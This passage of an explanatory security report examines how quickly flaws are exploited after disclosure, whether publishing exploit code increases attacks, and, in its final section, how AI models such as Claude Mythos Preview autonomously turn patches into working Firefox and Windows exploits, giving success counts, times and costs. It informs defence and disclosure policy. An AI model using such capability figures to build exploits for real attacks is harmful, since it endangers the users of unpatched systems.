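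- A search engine for internet-connected devices turned up about 19,000 firewalls of one make.
- About 5,000 of them answered a scan with their software version.
- The group kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran one particular version of PHP, which left 240.
- It attacked these automatically and gained control of 25.

Dream concluded that the group had written its own exploit for this make of firewall rather than copying a public one. The group combined it with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, then stole login details from the network of an organisation connected to the US government. The group had the AI coding agent Claude Code on its servers, and the style of its nearly 40 scripts also suggested AI help, but neither fact shows how much the AI contributed. Accounts differ slightly on the numbers. Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers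 Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, reports two servers at the US organisation, while The Hacker News reports three. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives a total of 24 firewalls.

PHP2Shell's time to exploit of minus four days therefore counts mere attempts. If only publicly documented break-ins count, it was plus four.

The danger continued after October. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the patches two weeks after their release. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same route. The security company Trail of Bits also has an exploit that its chief executive describes as production-grade and effective against ordinary servers with ASLR switched on. The company had not released it as of late October.

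By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the affair had been an emergency or an overreaction. As a precaution, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day the patches came out, and Japanese banks suspended services. Some of these shutdowns may have prevented break-ins. But tens of millions of servers were still vulnerable, so the difficulty of the exploit probably did more than patching to prevent a mass compromise.

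### What separates a wide spread from a narrow one?

| Case | What outsiders received | Reliability | Exposed systems | How it spread | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Finished exploit and toolkit | High on common versions of Windows | Computers on the internet and inside office networks | By itself, once WannaCry's authors added the code | Patch available 59 days before WannaCry |
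| Mirai | Complete botnet software | High on devices with factory passwords | Hundreds of thousands of devices | Infected devices searched for more | Rare, since few owners update a camera |
| React2Shell | Working exploit one day after the patch | Nearly 100% in tests by the security company Wiz | At least 165,000 addresses | Attackers scanned for targets | Began one day before the exploit appeared |
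| PHP2Shell | Screenshots, then PoCs that mostly failed | Low on normally configured servers | About 41 million services | Attackers scanned for targets | Nearly 30 million servers not updated after two weeks |

The number of exposed systems is a poor guide to the number of victims. The security company Censys found roughly 250 times as many PHP services running affected versions as there were addresses vulnerable to React2Shell in the monitoring group Shadowserver's count, but React2Shell produced far more known victims. In the earlier formula, N was very large for PHP, but s, the share of attacks that succeed, was close to zero for most attackers.

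Reliability seems to matter most, and it depends partly on the type of flaw. React2Shell was a mistake in how a program interpreted incoming data, so the same input worked on almost any vulnerable server. PHP2Shell involved corrupting a program's memory, so whether an attack works depends on how each server has arranged that memory. EternalBlue also corrupted memory, but the NSA had used its exploit for years before outsiders got it. A release of the Trail of Bits exploit would resemble the EternalBlue leak more closely than anything that has happened with PHP2Shell so far.

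Skilled attackers can make up for a fragile exploit by choosing their targets. The group that Dream observed started with 19,000 firewalls and attacked 240 that were so similar that one exploit could work on many of them. It succeeded on about 10% of those 240, or 0.13% of the original 19,000. Selecting targets this way makes sense for a spy who wants a particular network, but a botnet operator who earns a few dollars from each machine would do better to wait for an exploit that works everywhere.

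A worm also changes the result, because each infected machine finds the next one. Once inside a network, it can reach computers there that are not directly connected to the internet. This is probably why WannaCry could hit 200,000 computers in a few days even though its authors were bad at extortion. Writing the code that spreads the infection takes some programming skill, so the people who first download an exploit may not be the ones who turn it into a worm, but Mirai's release included that code.

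Fast patching can end a widespread attack, but it seldom prevents one. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber found a serious flaw in WordPress, the most common software for building websites. Public PoCs appeared within hours of the patch, and Searchlight Cyber reported real attacks less than two days after it. Few website owners can update that quickly. Hosting companies can update thousands of customers at once, which probably explains the rapid drop in likely compromised addresses after the cPanel flaw of April 2026. The number fell from 44,000 to about 2,000 in four days as the large providers installed the patch, according to webhosting.today (2026).

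Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially as several features changed together. The choice of cases also skews the picture, because EternalBlue, Mirai and React2Shell are well known for the harm that followed, and PHP2Shell because so many people expected harm. Releases that led to nothing are rarely studied this closely. The archive that contained EternalBlue also held working exploits for the remote desktop service and the web server in older versions of Windows, and neither caused harm on WannaCry's scale.

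BlueKeep, another Windows flaw, did not lead to a worm even after an exploit became public. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2019 and warned that it could lead to another WannaCry. Nearly a million machines on the internet were vulnerable. A public exploit followed in September as part of the free attack toolkit Metasploit. About eight weeks later, someone used it to install cryptocurrency miners, but the exploit was unreliable and crashed many of the machines. Researchers noticed the campaign because their decoy computers kept restarting.

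## How soon after disclosure are flaws exploited?

Attackers took almost six months to exploit BlueKeep after Microsoft patched it, while the first attempts against PHP2Shell came four days before the patches. Several organisations calculate an average time to exploit across hundreds of flaws. They measure different things, so their averages for the same year can differ by hundreds of days. Most of the averages have fallen sharply, some from years to days, which might suggest that attacking has become easier for everyone.

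### What each measurement counts

Most flaws have no public exploit code, but when it is published, it usually appears quickly. The academic study *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) tracked when exploit code was published, not when attacks occurred. It found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws with CVE numbers over six years, or about 4%. The median exploit appeared after two days, but the mean was 91 days because some came out much later. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found a similar pattern in 63,862 flaws that received CVE numbers between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2.6% had a public proof of concept (PoC), but 56% of those PoCs appeared in less than a week.

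Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculates the average time between a flaw's patch and its first known exploitation. This fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. The average for 2024 was minus one day, meaning that exploitation came before the patch on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimated minus seven days for 2025.

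The security company Flashpoint counts from disclosure instead of from the patch. Its *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that the average time to the first observed exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines public lists of exploited flaws, groups the flaws by the year in their CVE number. Its *Methodology* gives both a median and a mean that excludes the highest and lowest 5% of values. The table shows all these figures in days. Mandiant's first three figures each cover more than one year.

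| Year | Mandiant, mean | Flashpoint, mean | Zero Day Clock, mean | Zero Day Clock, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | – | 830 | 771 |
| 2020 | 44 | 745 | 487 | 231 |
| 2022 | 32 | 405 | 263 | 68 |
| 2023 | 5 | 296 | 127 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | −1 | 115 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | −7 | 44 | 21 | 0 |

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws, old and new, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The full distribution looks much less like a collapse in the time to exploitation than that rise does. The first evidence came within a month of publication for another 80 flaws, between a month and a year for 228, and after more than a year for 320, which is more than the 256 used by publication day. VulnCheck described the timing as highly consistent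 between 2024 and 2025.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers only severe flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days for flaws published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw after someone has seen an attack, so these times could fall because CISA lists flaws faster, even if attackers don't speed up. Rapid7 (2023) reported a median time to exploitation of one day for 2022, but its sample was 50 of that year's most notable flaws and attacks. Because the samples differ, comparing the two reports would wrongly suggest that attackers slowed down between 2022 and 2024.

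### Why the figures disagree

CVE records often give the wrong starting date for measuring time to exploitation. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the example of CVE-1999-0145, a mail-server flaw that became public in 1983. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that attackers exploited some more recent flaws after a public advisory but before the CVE record appeared. Measuring from the CVE record makes these N-days (flaws exploited after disclosure) look like zero-days.

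The timing of CVE numbers could explain part of the rise in VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by publication day, from 23.6% to 28.96%. The increase amounts to about 47 of the 884 flaws, and VulnCheck itself issued the CVE numbers for 81 of the 884, some through a partnership with Shadowserver. If it issued many of those numbers because attacks had already begun, the share would rise even if attackers were no faster.

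The date of the first attack is often even less certain. CISA's catalogue began in November 2021. If its listing is the only date available, a flaw from mid-2018 will appear to have gone unexploited for more than three years, even if attackers used it within a week. Zero Day Clock tries to reduce this problem for flaws from before 2022 by using dates from a database of exploit code, but an exploit may be published before or after the first attack.

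Jericho, who works on Flashpoint's vulnerability database, thinks Zero Day Clock's chart mostly reflects defects in the data, because almost nobody kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018. The two databases also differ for recent years. For 2024, Jericho found 89 zero-days in Flashpoint's data and 320 on Zero Day Clock. Jericho has a professional interest in the comparison, but a gap this large suggests that definitions and dating rules strongly affect the result.

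Better detection also lowers the average time to exploitation. When investigators discover an earlier attack, the measured interval gets shorter, and an apparent N-day may turn out to have been a zero-day. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) notes that zero-days may appear to have jumped in 2023 partly because similar attacks went undetected in previous years. Mandiant's figures are also approximate, since many reports give only the month or quarter of the first attack.

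Attackers have had less time to exploit recently disclosed flaws. When Flashpoint published its figures in early 2026, a flaw disclosed in mid-2025 had been public for only about eight months. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, as seems likely, its 2025 average could not have been close to 745 days, however slowly attackers acted. That average will probably rise as more late attacks come to light.

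Charts of the time from disclosure to exploitation can mislead when the flaws are recent. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reported that no flaws in the latest data remained unused after six weeks, compared with about 24% for the previous year. The chart includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited, and those from 2026 were too new to have long intervals between disclosure and exploitation. Even in May, Zero Day Clock had only 44 exploited flaws from 2026.

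VulnCheck avoids this bias because it groups flaws by when their exploitation came to light. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025 counts towards 2025. This may be why its timing figures changed so little while other averages fell sharply. However, its method can make old attacks look recent when a new data source reveals them. VulnCheck added a major new source in 2025 and began using its own decoy systems.

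### How one zero-day can make the average negative

The average time from patch to first attack can fall even if attackers exploit patched flaws no faster than before, when that average includes zero-days. Suppose researchers record one zero-day and four N-days in each of two years. The intervals below are invented.

| | Zero-day | N-days | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
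| First year | −20 days | 5, 10, 30 and 65 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| Second year | −310 days | 5, 10, 30 and 65 days | −40 days | 10 days |

The mean drops by 58 days and turns negative because one attacker kept a zero-day secret for longer. The four N-day intervals are the same in both years, so defenders have as much time to install patches as before.

A zero-day attack lasting 310 days is realistic. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites earlier research by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Zero Day Clock excludes cases where exploitation began more than 180 days before disclosure, on the grounds that real campaigns typically start 30 to 90 days before it. This rule would exclude an attack of average length in Bilge and Dumitraş's study. The rule limits the effect of extreme cases,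 but the average time from disclosure to exploitation can still fall if zero-days make up a larger share of the sample. On Zero Day Clock, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% for 2018 to 54% for 2025.

Leaving out attacks that have not happened yet can also make an average negative. The example contradicts StackHawk (2026), which acknowledged that recent years are incomplete but argued that this can only pull the figure towards zero. If researchers calculated the first year's mean when all five flaws had been public for two weeks, they would have only the intervals of −20, 5 and 10 days, which average about −2 days. The mean would rise to 18 days once the attacks at 30 and 65 days had happened.

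For these reasons, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) splits Mandiant's 2023 data in a similar way, into 97 zero-days and 41 N-days. CPO Magazine reported that attackers exploited 12% of the N-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which works out at 5, 12 and 23 flaws. Only two of the N-days took longer than six months to be exploited, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter of the exploited flaws did.

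These N-day figures are better evidence than the average of minus seven days that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. Mandiant published them in October 2024, when even the newest flaws had been public for more than nine months, so attacks that came too late to be counted probably explain only part of the difference. However, 41 flaws is a small sample, and an N-day attack within 24 hours may come from a highly skilled group.

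### Does a shorter time mean that weaker attackers have caught up?

Time to exploit measures only how soon the first known attacker used a flaw, and that attacker is often highly capable. TechInformed reported that commercial spyware vendors accounted for more of the 2025 zero-day attacks that Google could attribute than traditional state espionage groups did, and neither is a low-tier attacker. Kutscher discusses the average time to exploit of minus seven days alongside espionage groups that break into network devices and stay hidden for months.

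The mix of attackers Mandiant investigated also changed in 2025. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the groups it observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). More espionage cases could lower the average time to exploitation even if novices were no more capable. The number of zero-days has not grown steadily either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so its negative average is weak evidence that AI had passed expert skill to novices by then.

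The average can also miss a change among weaker attackers. For example, a state group might attack a flaw seven days before the patch, and criminals using a public exploit might follow 60 days after the patch. A year later, a state group might attack another flaw seven days before its patch, with criminals following only two days after the patch. The gap between the strong and weak attackers would have shrunk from 67 days to nine, but the time to exploit would be minus seven days in both cases.

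Measuring how far an ability has spread requires other evidence:

- **The number of distinct attackers, and their tiers.** At least two groups used a SharePoint flaw before Microsoft's patches in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, Help Net Security reported. Newcomers are not necessarily weak, though. After SAP patched a flaw in its business software in April 2025, several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using it.
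- **The volume of attacks after an exploit becomes public, compared with the volume before.** Successful attacks matter most, since millions of attempts can fail, as they did with PHP2Shell.
- **The share of attacks that use copied code.** Investigators can compare the data an attacker sent with the public exploit. If most new attackers sent nearly the same thing, they probably did not develop it independently.

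Flashpoint examined leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta and found that 54 of the 65 flaws its members discussed were already known to have been used in attacks. This suggests that the group relied mainly on flaws that others had exploited first, although the count doesn't show how much of its code was copied.

Public records seldom contain enough detail for such comparisons. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy searched open, machine-readable sources for dates relating to 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation as of 3 November 2026:

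| Event | Share of flaws with a date |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 98.1% |
| First public exploit | 36.4% |
| First recorded patch | 15.7% |
| Report to the software's maker | 0% |

Almost all the flaws had a recorded exploitation date, but for 2,401 of them it was just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 had a first-hand observation of exploitation, nearly always from Shadowserver's decoys, which can detect only attacks that reach them. Catalogues also sometimes add many old flaws at once, and for 1,041 flaws the recorded date was a day when a catalogue published or imported such a batch.

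Small mistakes in these records can create many false zero-days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first found 458 flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure. But one data-collection program had labelled the publication of exploits as attacks, which affected 40% of their exploitation dates. Correcting this reduced the count to 86. Another catalogue had copied publication dates into the field for listing dates, which would have raised the final count from 69 to 157 if left uncorrected.

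Only about a third of these flaws can therefore be used to study whether attacks increased after an exploit's release, and even for those the recorded exploit dates are doubtful. Among the flaws with a public exploit dated after disclosure, the median delay between disclosure and exploit was 610 days, compared with the two days that Householder and colleagues found. The two studies cover different flaws, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also warn that their sources miss exploits that first appeared elsewhere, and that a recorded proof of concept may not work. They want catalogues to publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the date of listing. That would make measurements of time to exploit more accurate, but counting attackers and recognising copied code would still require records of the attacks.

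## Does publishing exploit code cause more attacks?

Attacks on a flaw often multiply once it becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured the increase with records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and looked up when each file first appeared on any of the computers. For 18 flaws, the zero-days mentioned earlier, at least one file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold.

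That figure counts different malicious files, and criminals can make many of those by repackaging one exploit. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large a rise. They thought it more likely that other malware writers had reused exploits already known to work in real attacks. Their method probably also undercounts early attacks, since it misses any file that attackers stopped using before Symantec learned to recognise it. A more basic problem is that they measured the rise from the date each flaw was disclosed. A flaw's description, its patch and exploit code may all come out within days of one another, so we cannot tell from the rise how much the code contributed.

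### Flaws with and without public code

Kenna Security, which helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, studied exploit code directly with the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The resulting report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It combines scans of 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organisations with attack records from the security company Fortinet and others.

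When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, with a mean of 63 days instead of 53. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity, spread over six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, Cyentia Institute put the difference at nearly 30 times.

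Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of all the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code, but Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* reports that flaws with public code accounted for about 85% of the volume of exploitation. We would expect this pattern if skilled attackers write their own exploits and mass attackers mostly copy public ones.

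Kenna's 98-day figure is easy to confuse with the 47 days it published in the previous volume of the series. Kenna Security's press release *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) explains that the earlier figure is based on 473 exploited flaws from 2019 alone. Each figure is the difference between the averages for two groups of flaws, those where the code came out before the patch and those where it didn't. Kenna has called each one a head start for attackers, but the researchers did not measure how long defenders have to wait before they can do anything. The estimate doubled when they added three more years of flaws, so it evidently depends heavily on the sample.

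The measured time to attack also depends on the date from which it is counted. Suppose researchers publish exploit code for two flaws ten days after disclosure, and attacks on both start ten days later. One vendor releases a patch on the day of disclosure, and the other takes 60 days. Attacks on the first flaw then start 20 days after its patch, while attacks on the second start 40 days before its patch. The 60-day difference is due entirely to the slower vendor, since the code had the same effect in both cases.

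### Other explanations for the link

Researchers and attackers both prefer flaws in popular software that are easy to exploit, so attackers might have favoured the flaws with public code even if nobody had published it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are in popular products and receive 1,000 attacks each, while the other 900 receive ten each, whether or not their code is public. If researchers publish code for half of the popular flaws and 5% of the obscure ones, the flaws with code average about 531 attacks and those without about 65, even though publication caused none of this eightfold difference.

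Published code also makes attacks easier to detect, because security companies can use it to write attack signatures for their products. Kenna Security acknowledged in its press release that releasing code might speed up detection rather than exploitation. Its *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first report in the series, found that detections jump fivefold when code comes out, and some of that jump could be attacks that were already happening undetected. But better detection is a poor explanation for the 98 days, because signatures arrived later for flaws whose code preceded the patch, which should have made the first attacks on those flaws appear later too.

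The software's maker may be a third common cause. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, 2026), exploit developers said they sometimes publish because a company has ignored their report. Such a company may also be slow to write patches or make them hard to install. According to Cyentia Institute, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. With a range that wide, a few more hard-to-patch products in one group could explain the whole ten-day difference in repair times.

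Some attacks can nevertheless be traced to published code. In February 2023, Fortinet patched a flaw in FortiNAC, a product that controls which devices may join a network. Researchers published a PoC the following week, and six days later attacks reached decoys run by the security company Trustwave. SC Media reported that all the attackers Trustwave observed used modified versions of the public code, and that some changed little more than the address of their control server. Almost all the attack attempts in Trustwave's six-month study came from three botnets, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar case from 2018, in which a PoC for a Windows flaw led to attacks within two days.

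These cases show that publication can cause attacks, but not how many attacks would have happened anyway, since a botnet operator without this exploit might have used another.

### Comparing ways of disclosing a flaw

Better estimates come from comparing flaws that became public in different ways. Some security companies buy flaws from researchers and use them to build filters that protect their customers before the details come out. Around 2013 these programmes paid up to $10,000 per flaw, and they had handled about 10% of the flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, according to Bilge and Dumitras. Critics worried that the programmes would leak information to attackers. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) tested this in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, using two years of security alerts, and found that flaws disclosed through the programmes were less likely to be exploited, that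 exploitation spread less widely, and that attackers made fewer attempts.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the maker or security companies hear first. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks overall under full disclosure.

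Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, so the total did not rise. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra took this as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up defences, so attackers give up earlier and turn to other flaws. For that reason, they did not conclude that limited disclosure is better. The attacks could also have ended sooner because attackers had already reached most of the vulnerable systems. Even if Ransbotham and Mitra are right, firms that respond quickly get most of the benefit, and those that respond slowly face the same attacks with less time to prepare. The effect of full disclosure was stronger when many flaws came out at once and security staff were presumably overworked.

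The flaws were not randomly assigned to these channels. A researcher may sell a valuable flaw but post a minor one on a mailing list, or go public after the maker refuses to reply. Full disclosure can also mean publishing the details without working code, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the code. It still avoids comparing widely known flaws with flaws that hardly anyone noticed, and its results for timing and spread agree with Kenna's. Publication probably makes attacks earlier and more widespread, but whether it increases their total number is much less certain.

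### What defenders gain from published code

Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, defends publication in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. McKee accepts that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand and that this makes exploitation more likely. But he argues that capable attackers will write their own exploit for any flaw worth exploiting. If nobody publishes, they know exactly how the attack works while defenders do not. Published code lets a security team check whether its defences stop the attack, and lets its suppliers write rules to detect it. Others add that code proves a flaw is real, which puts pressure on a maker reluctant to fix it and helps busy administrators decide what to fix first.

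Kenna's data support this argument's premise, since most exploited flaws had no public code. Withholding code would not have protected systems with those flaws. But most attacks targeted flaws that did have public code, so the benefit to defenders has to be weighed against a large number of less skilled attacks.

The evidence on detection rules is against publishing exploit code before a patch, because the rules came later in those cases. Cyentia Institute attributed this to the greater speed of coordinated disclosure. The finding has little bearing on code published after a patch, when the coordinated work is already complete. It also predates the AI tools that, according to McKee, can produce a detection rule from an exploit within seconds. Security companies don't necessarily need public code to write detection rules. According to Peterson, VulnCheck's team writes its own exploits, runs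 them on test systems and builds detections from the results. The programmes that buy flaws also produced filters without publishing how to exploit those flaws. Defenders who can't afford such services depend most on public code.

Published exploit code often doesn't come with enough information to use it for testing. For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 public sources and had eight security experts try to reproduce 150 flaws by following them. Using the reports as published, the experts reproduced only 42 (28%). Reports typically lacked about 30% of the important details, especially how to set up the vulnerable system and how to trigger the flaw. The experts reproduced 78.7% of the flaws when they combined information from several sources and used language models to fill gaps and diagnose errors.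 Reproducing a flaw on a test system, as they did, is still easier than attacking a real one.

Publishing incomplete exploit code has an advantage because a professional tester can often repair it, while a script kiddie can't. The advantage shrinks if a language model can supply the missing parts for anyone who asks.

VulnCheck's reviewers had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups in 2026 by mid-August, compared with roughly 20,000 in all of 2025. They accepted 45% of new GitHub repositories, down from about 51% over the previous couple of years. GitHub accounts for only 14% to 20% of the exploit code VulnCheck tracks, so these rates do not mean that half of all public exploits are worthless. Peterson describes one of the more convincing fakes, for a flaw in libssh2, software that programs use to make encrypted connections. An attack could reach the flaw only by using a particular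 kind of encryption, and the fake used none. In another case, someone had added a few lines to VulnCheck's own scanner so that it downloaded and ran malware on the user's computer.

Bad code also weakens the argument that a PoC shows which flaws matter. According to Peterson, many commercial security products count GitHub repositories as a sign of risk without checking what is in them. Suciu and colleagues found that even the existence of a genuine PoC is a poor predictor of a working exploit, because most PoCs only crash or hang the program. The code itself was a better predictor, since a complicated PoC tends to mean that a full exploit will be complicated too. Their model used such clues along with technical write-ups. Of the flaws it flagged a month after disclosure, 86% were ones for which someone developed a working exploit, compared with 49% of those flagged by existing methods.

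An administrator deciding what to patch doesn't need to know whether public code causes attacks or merely accompanies them. If attackers exploit 20% of flaws with public code and 2.6% of the others, an administrator with limited time should start with the flaws that have public code. Kenna's repair times suggest that many organisations did not do this, at least when the code came out before a patch was available.

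### Deadlines and pressure on software makers

Repair times measure how quickly customers install a patch, not whether publication makes the software's maker write one sooner. The economic argument that publication speeds up patches rests on the maker bearing only part of the damage its flaws cause. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a maker that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. In this model, the maker typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and the public body should shorten the secrecy period to get the patch released sooner.

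A simpler model with invented numbers shows how this works. A patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days spent on it, so rushing is expensive. Attacks do $1,000 of damage a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public, until the patch ends them. The maker bears a quarter of the damage. With no deadline, it minimises:

3,600,000/t + 250t

The maker's best choice is t = 120 days. For society as a whole, the second term is 1,000t, so the best choice is 60 days.

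| Deadline for disclosure | Patch released | Cost of the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | $95,000 | $110,000 | $205,000 |

A disclosure deadline helps only if meeting it costs the maker less than missing it. With a 60-day deadline, the maker finishes the patch on the day of disclosure, because each day of delay after that would cost it $2,500. A 30-day deadline also speeds up the patch, but the maker finds it cheaper to be eight days late than to work any faster, and those eight days result in $80,000 of damage.

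Threatening to publish a working exploit at the deadline puts more pressure on the maker than threatening to publish the details alone. If publishing the exploit raised the damage to $40,000 a day, the maker would meet even the 30-day deadline, and the total would fall to $150,000. But if a maker could not or would not produce a patch, its customers would suffer four times as much damage as if only the details were published.

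Arora, Telang and Xu added that giving a maker longer does not always lead to a better patch. They also noted that if some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. Such workarounds can sometimes increase the total harm, though, because customers who can use them may leave the others worse off.

### Why developers publish

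Exploit developers sometimes use publication as a threat, though less systematically than in the model. Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 of them and found that whether and how they disclosed a flaw depended most on the vendor's response. One reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no meaningful reply and published his script online. A patch arrived three days later. Supporters of publication hope for such results, but Microsoft may already have been working on the fix. Another developer avoided threats because mentioning a deadline in the first message tends to bring in the company's lawyers.

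Pressure was only one of their reasons. Several enjoyed the craft, and one said that writing a fully weaponised exploit was the most fun. Another admitted that ego played a part, because a working exploit proves that its author understands the flaw. Others published to help people reproduce and fix problems. The motive affects how dangerous the code is. A crash is usually enough to show a maker that something is wrong, but someone who wants to show skill has a reason to make the exploit reliable and automatic, which is also what an unskilled attacker needs.

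The developers differed on how responsible they were for misuse. The paper's title comes from one who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone. Another had helped write a full exploit that was later misused, affecting several organisations, and he distanced himself from the work afterwards. Some now share code only with a national agency that coordinates disclosure. One rarely shares his code even with the maker, because he has heard of reports sent to makers appearing online days later.

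Al Alsadi and colleagues checked many of the accounts against public records or live demonstrations, but the sample cannot show how common each motive is. All 16 participants were men, the researchers found most of them through professional networks, and people who publish recklessly or sell to criminals had little reason to take part. However, one participant said he used to sell exploits.

Several developers preferred to wait for a patch before publishing, and one held back his weaponised exploits for a year or two after the patch came out. Waiting gives customers time to install the fix, but others can still find the flaw in the meantime. Another developer uses patch diffing, which compares the software before and after a patch, to find what the maker repaired. Sometimes the repair is a single changed line.

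## How far can AI models turn a patch into an exploit without an expert?

A software maker can ask researchers to keep exploit code private, but it has to give the patch to every customer. Working back from a patch to an exploit has been slow, specialised work. When an exploit developer withholds working code for a year or two after the patch, the delay protects customers only from attackers who cannot rebuild the exploit themselves. If an AI model can rebuild it cheaply from the patch, withholding the code delays attackers by little more than the hours the model needs.

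In 2024, the state of the art was GPT-4 exploiting 13 of 15 known flaws from their public descriptions, which Fang and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Two experiments in 2026 started from patches and had harder targets, a browser and an operating system.

### Anthropic's experiment with Firefox and Windows

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested models from their employer, Anthropic. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. For the Firefox test, they chose 18 security patches to SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. Each model received the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, a severity rating from Firefox maker Mozilla, and working copies of SpiderMonkey from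 before and after the fix. It could run commands and edit text but had no internet access.

The models first wrote a proof of concept (PoC) that triggered a crash. A PoC counted only if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one, which showed that the model had found the flaw that the patch fixed. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. The fastest took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took 40 minutes or less.

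The models then tried to turn each crash into an exploit that could read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to open. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. These times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, calculated as if all the attempts ran in parallel.

Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. A model must work from the finished program, which lacks most of the names and structure that would explain what each part does. Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the kernel, the core of the operating system. All allowed privilege escalation, in which a user with limited rights takes full control of the computer. Mythos Preview triggered 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total, and built eight full privilege escalations for $15,700. Axios'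 *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the eight took about 5.7 hours.

| Result | Opus 4.8 (public model) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
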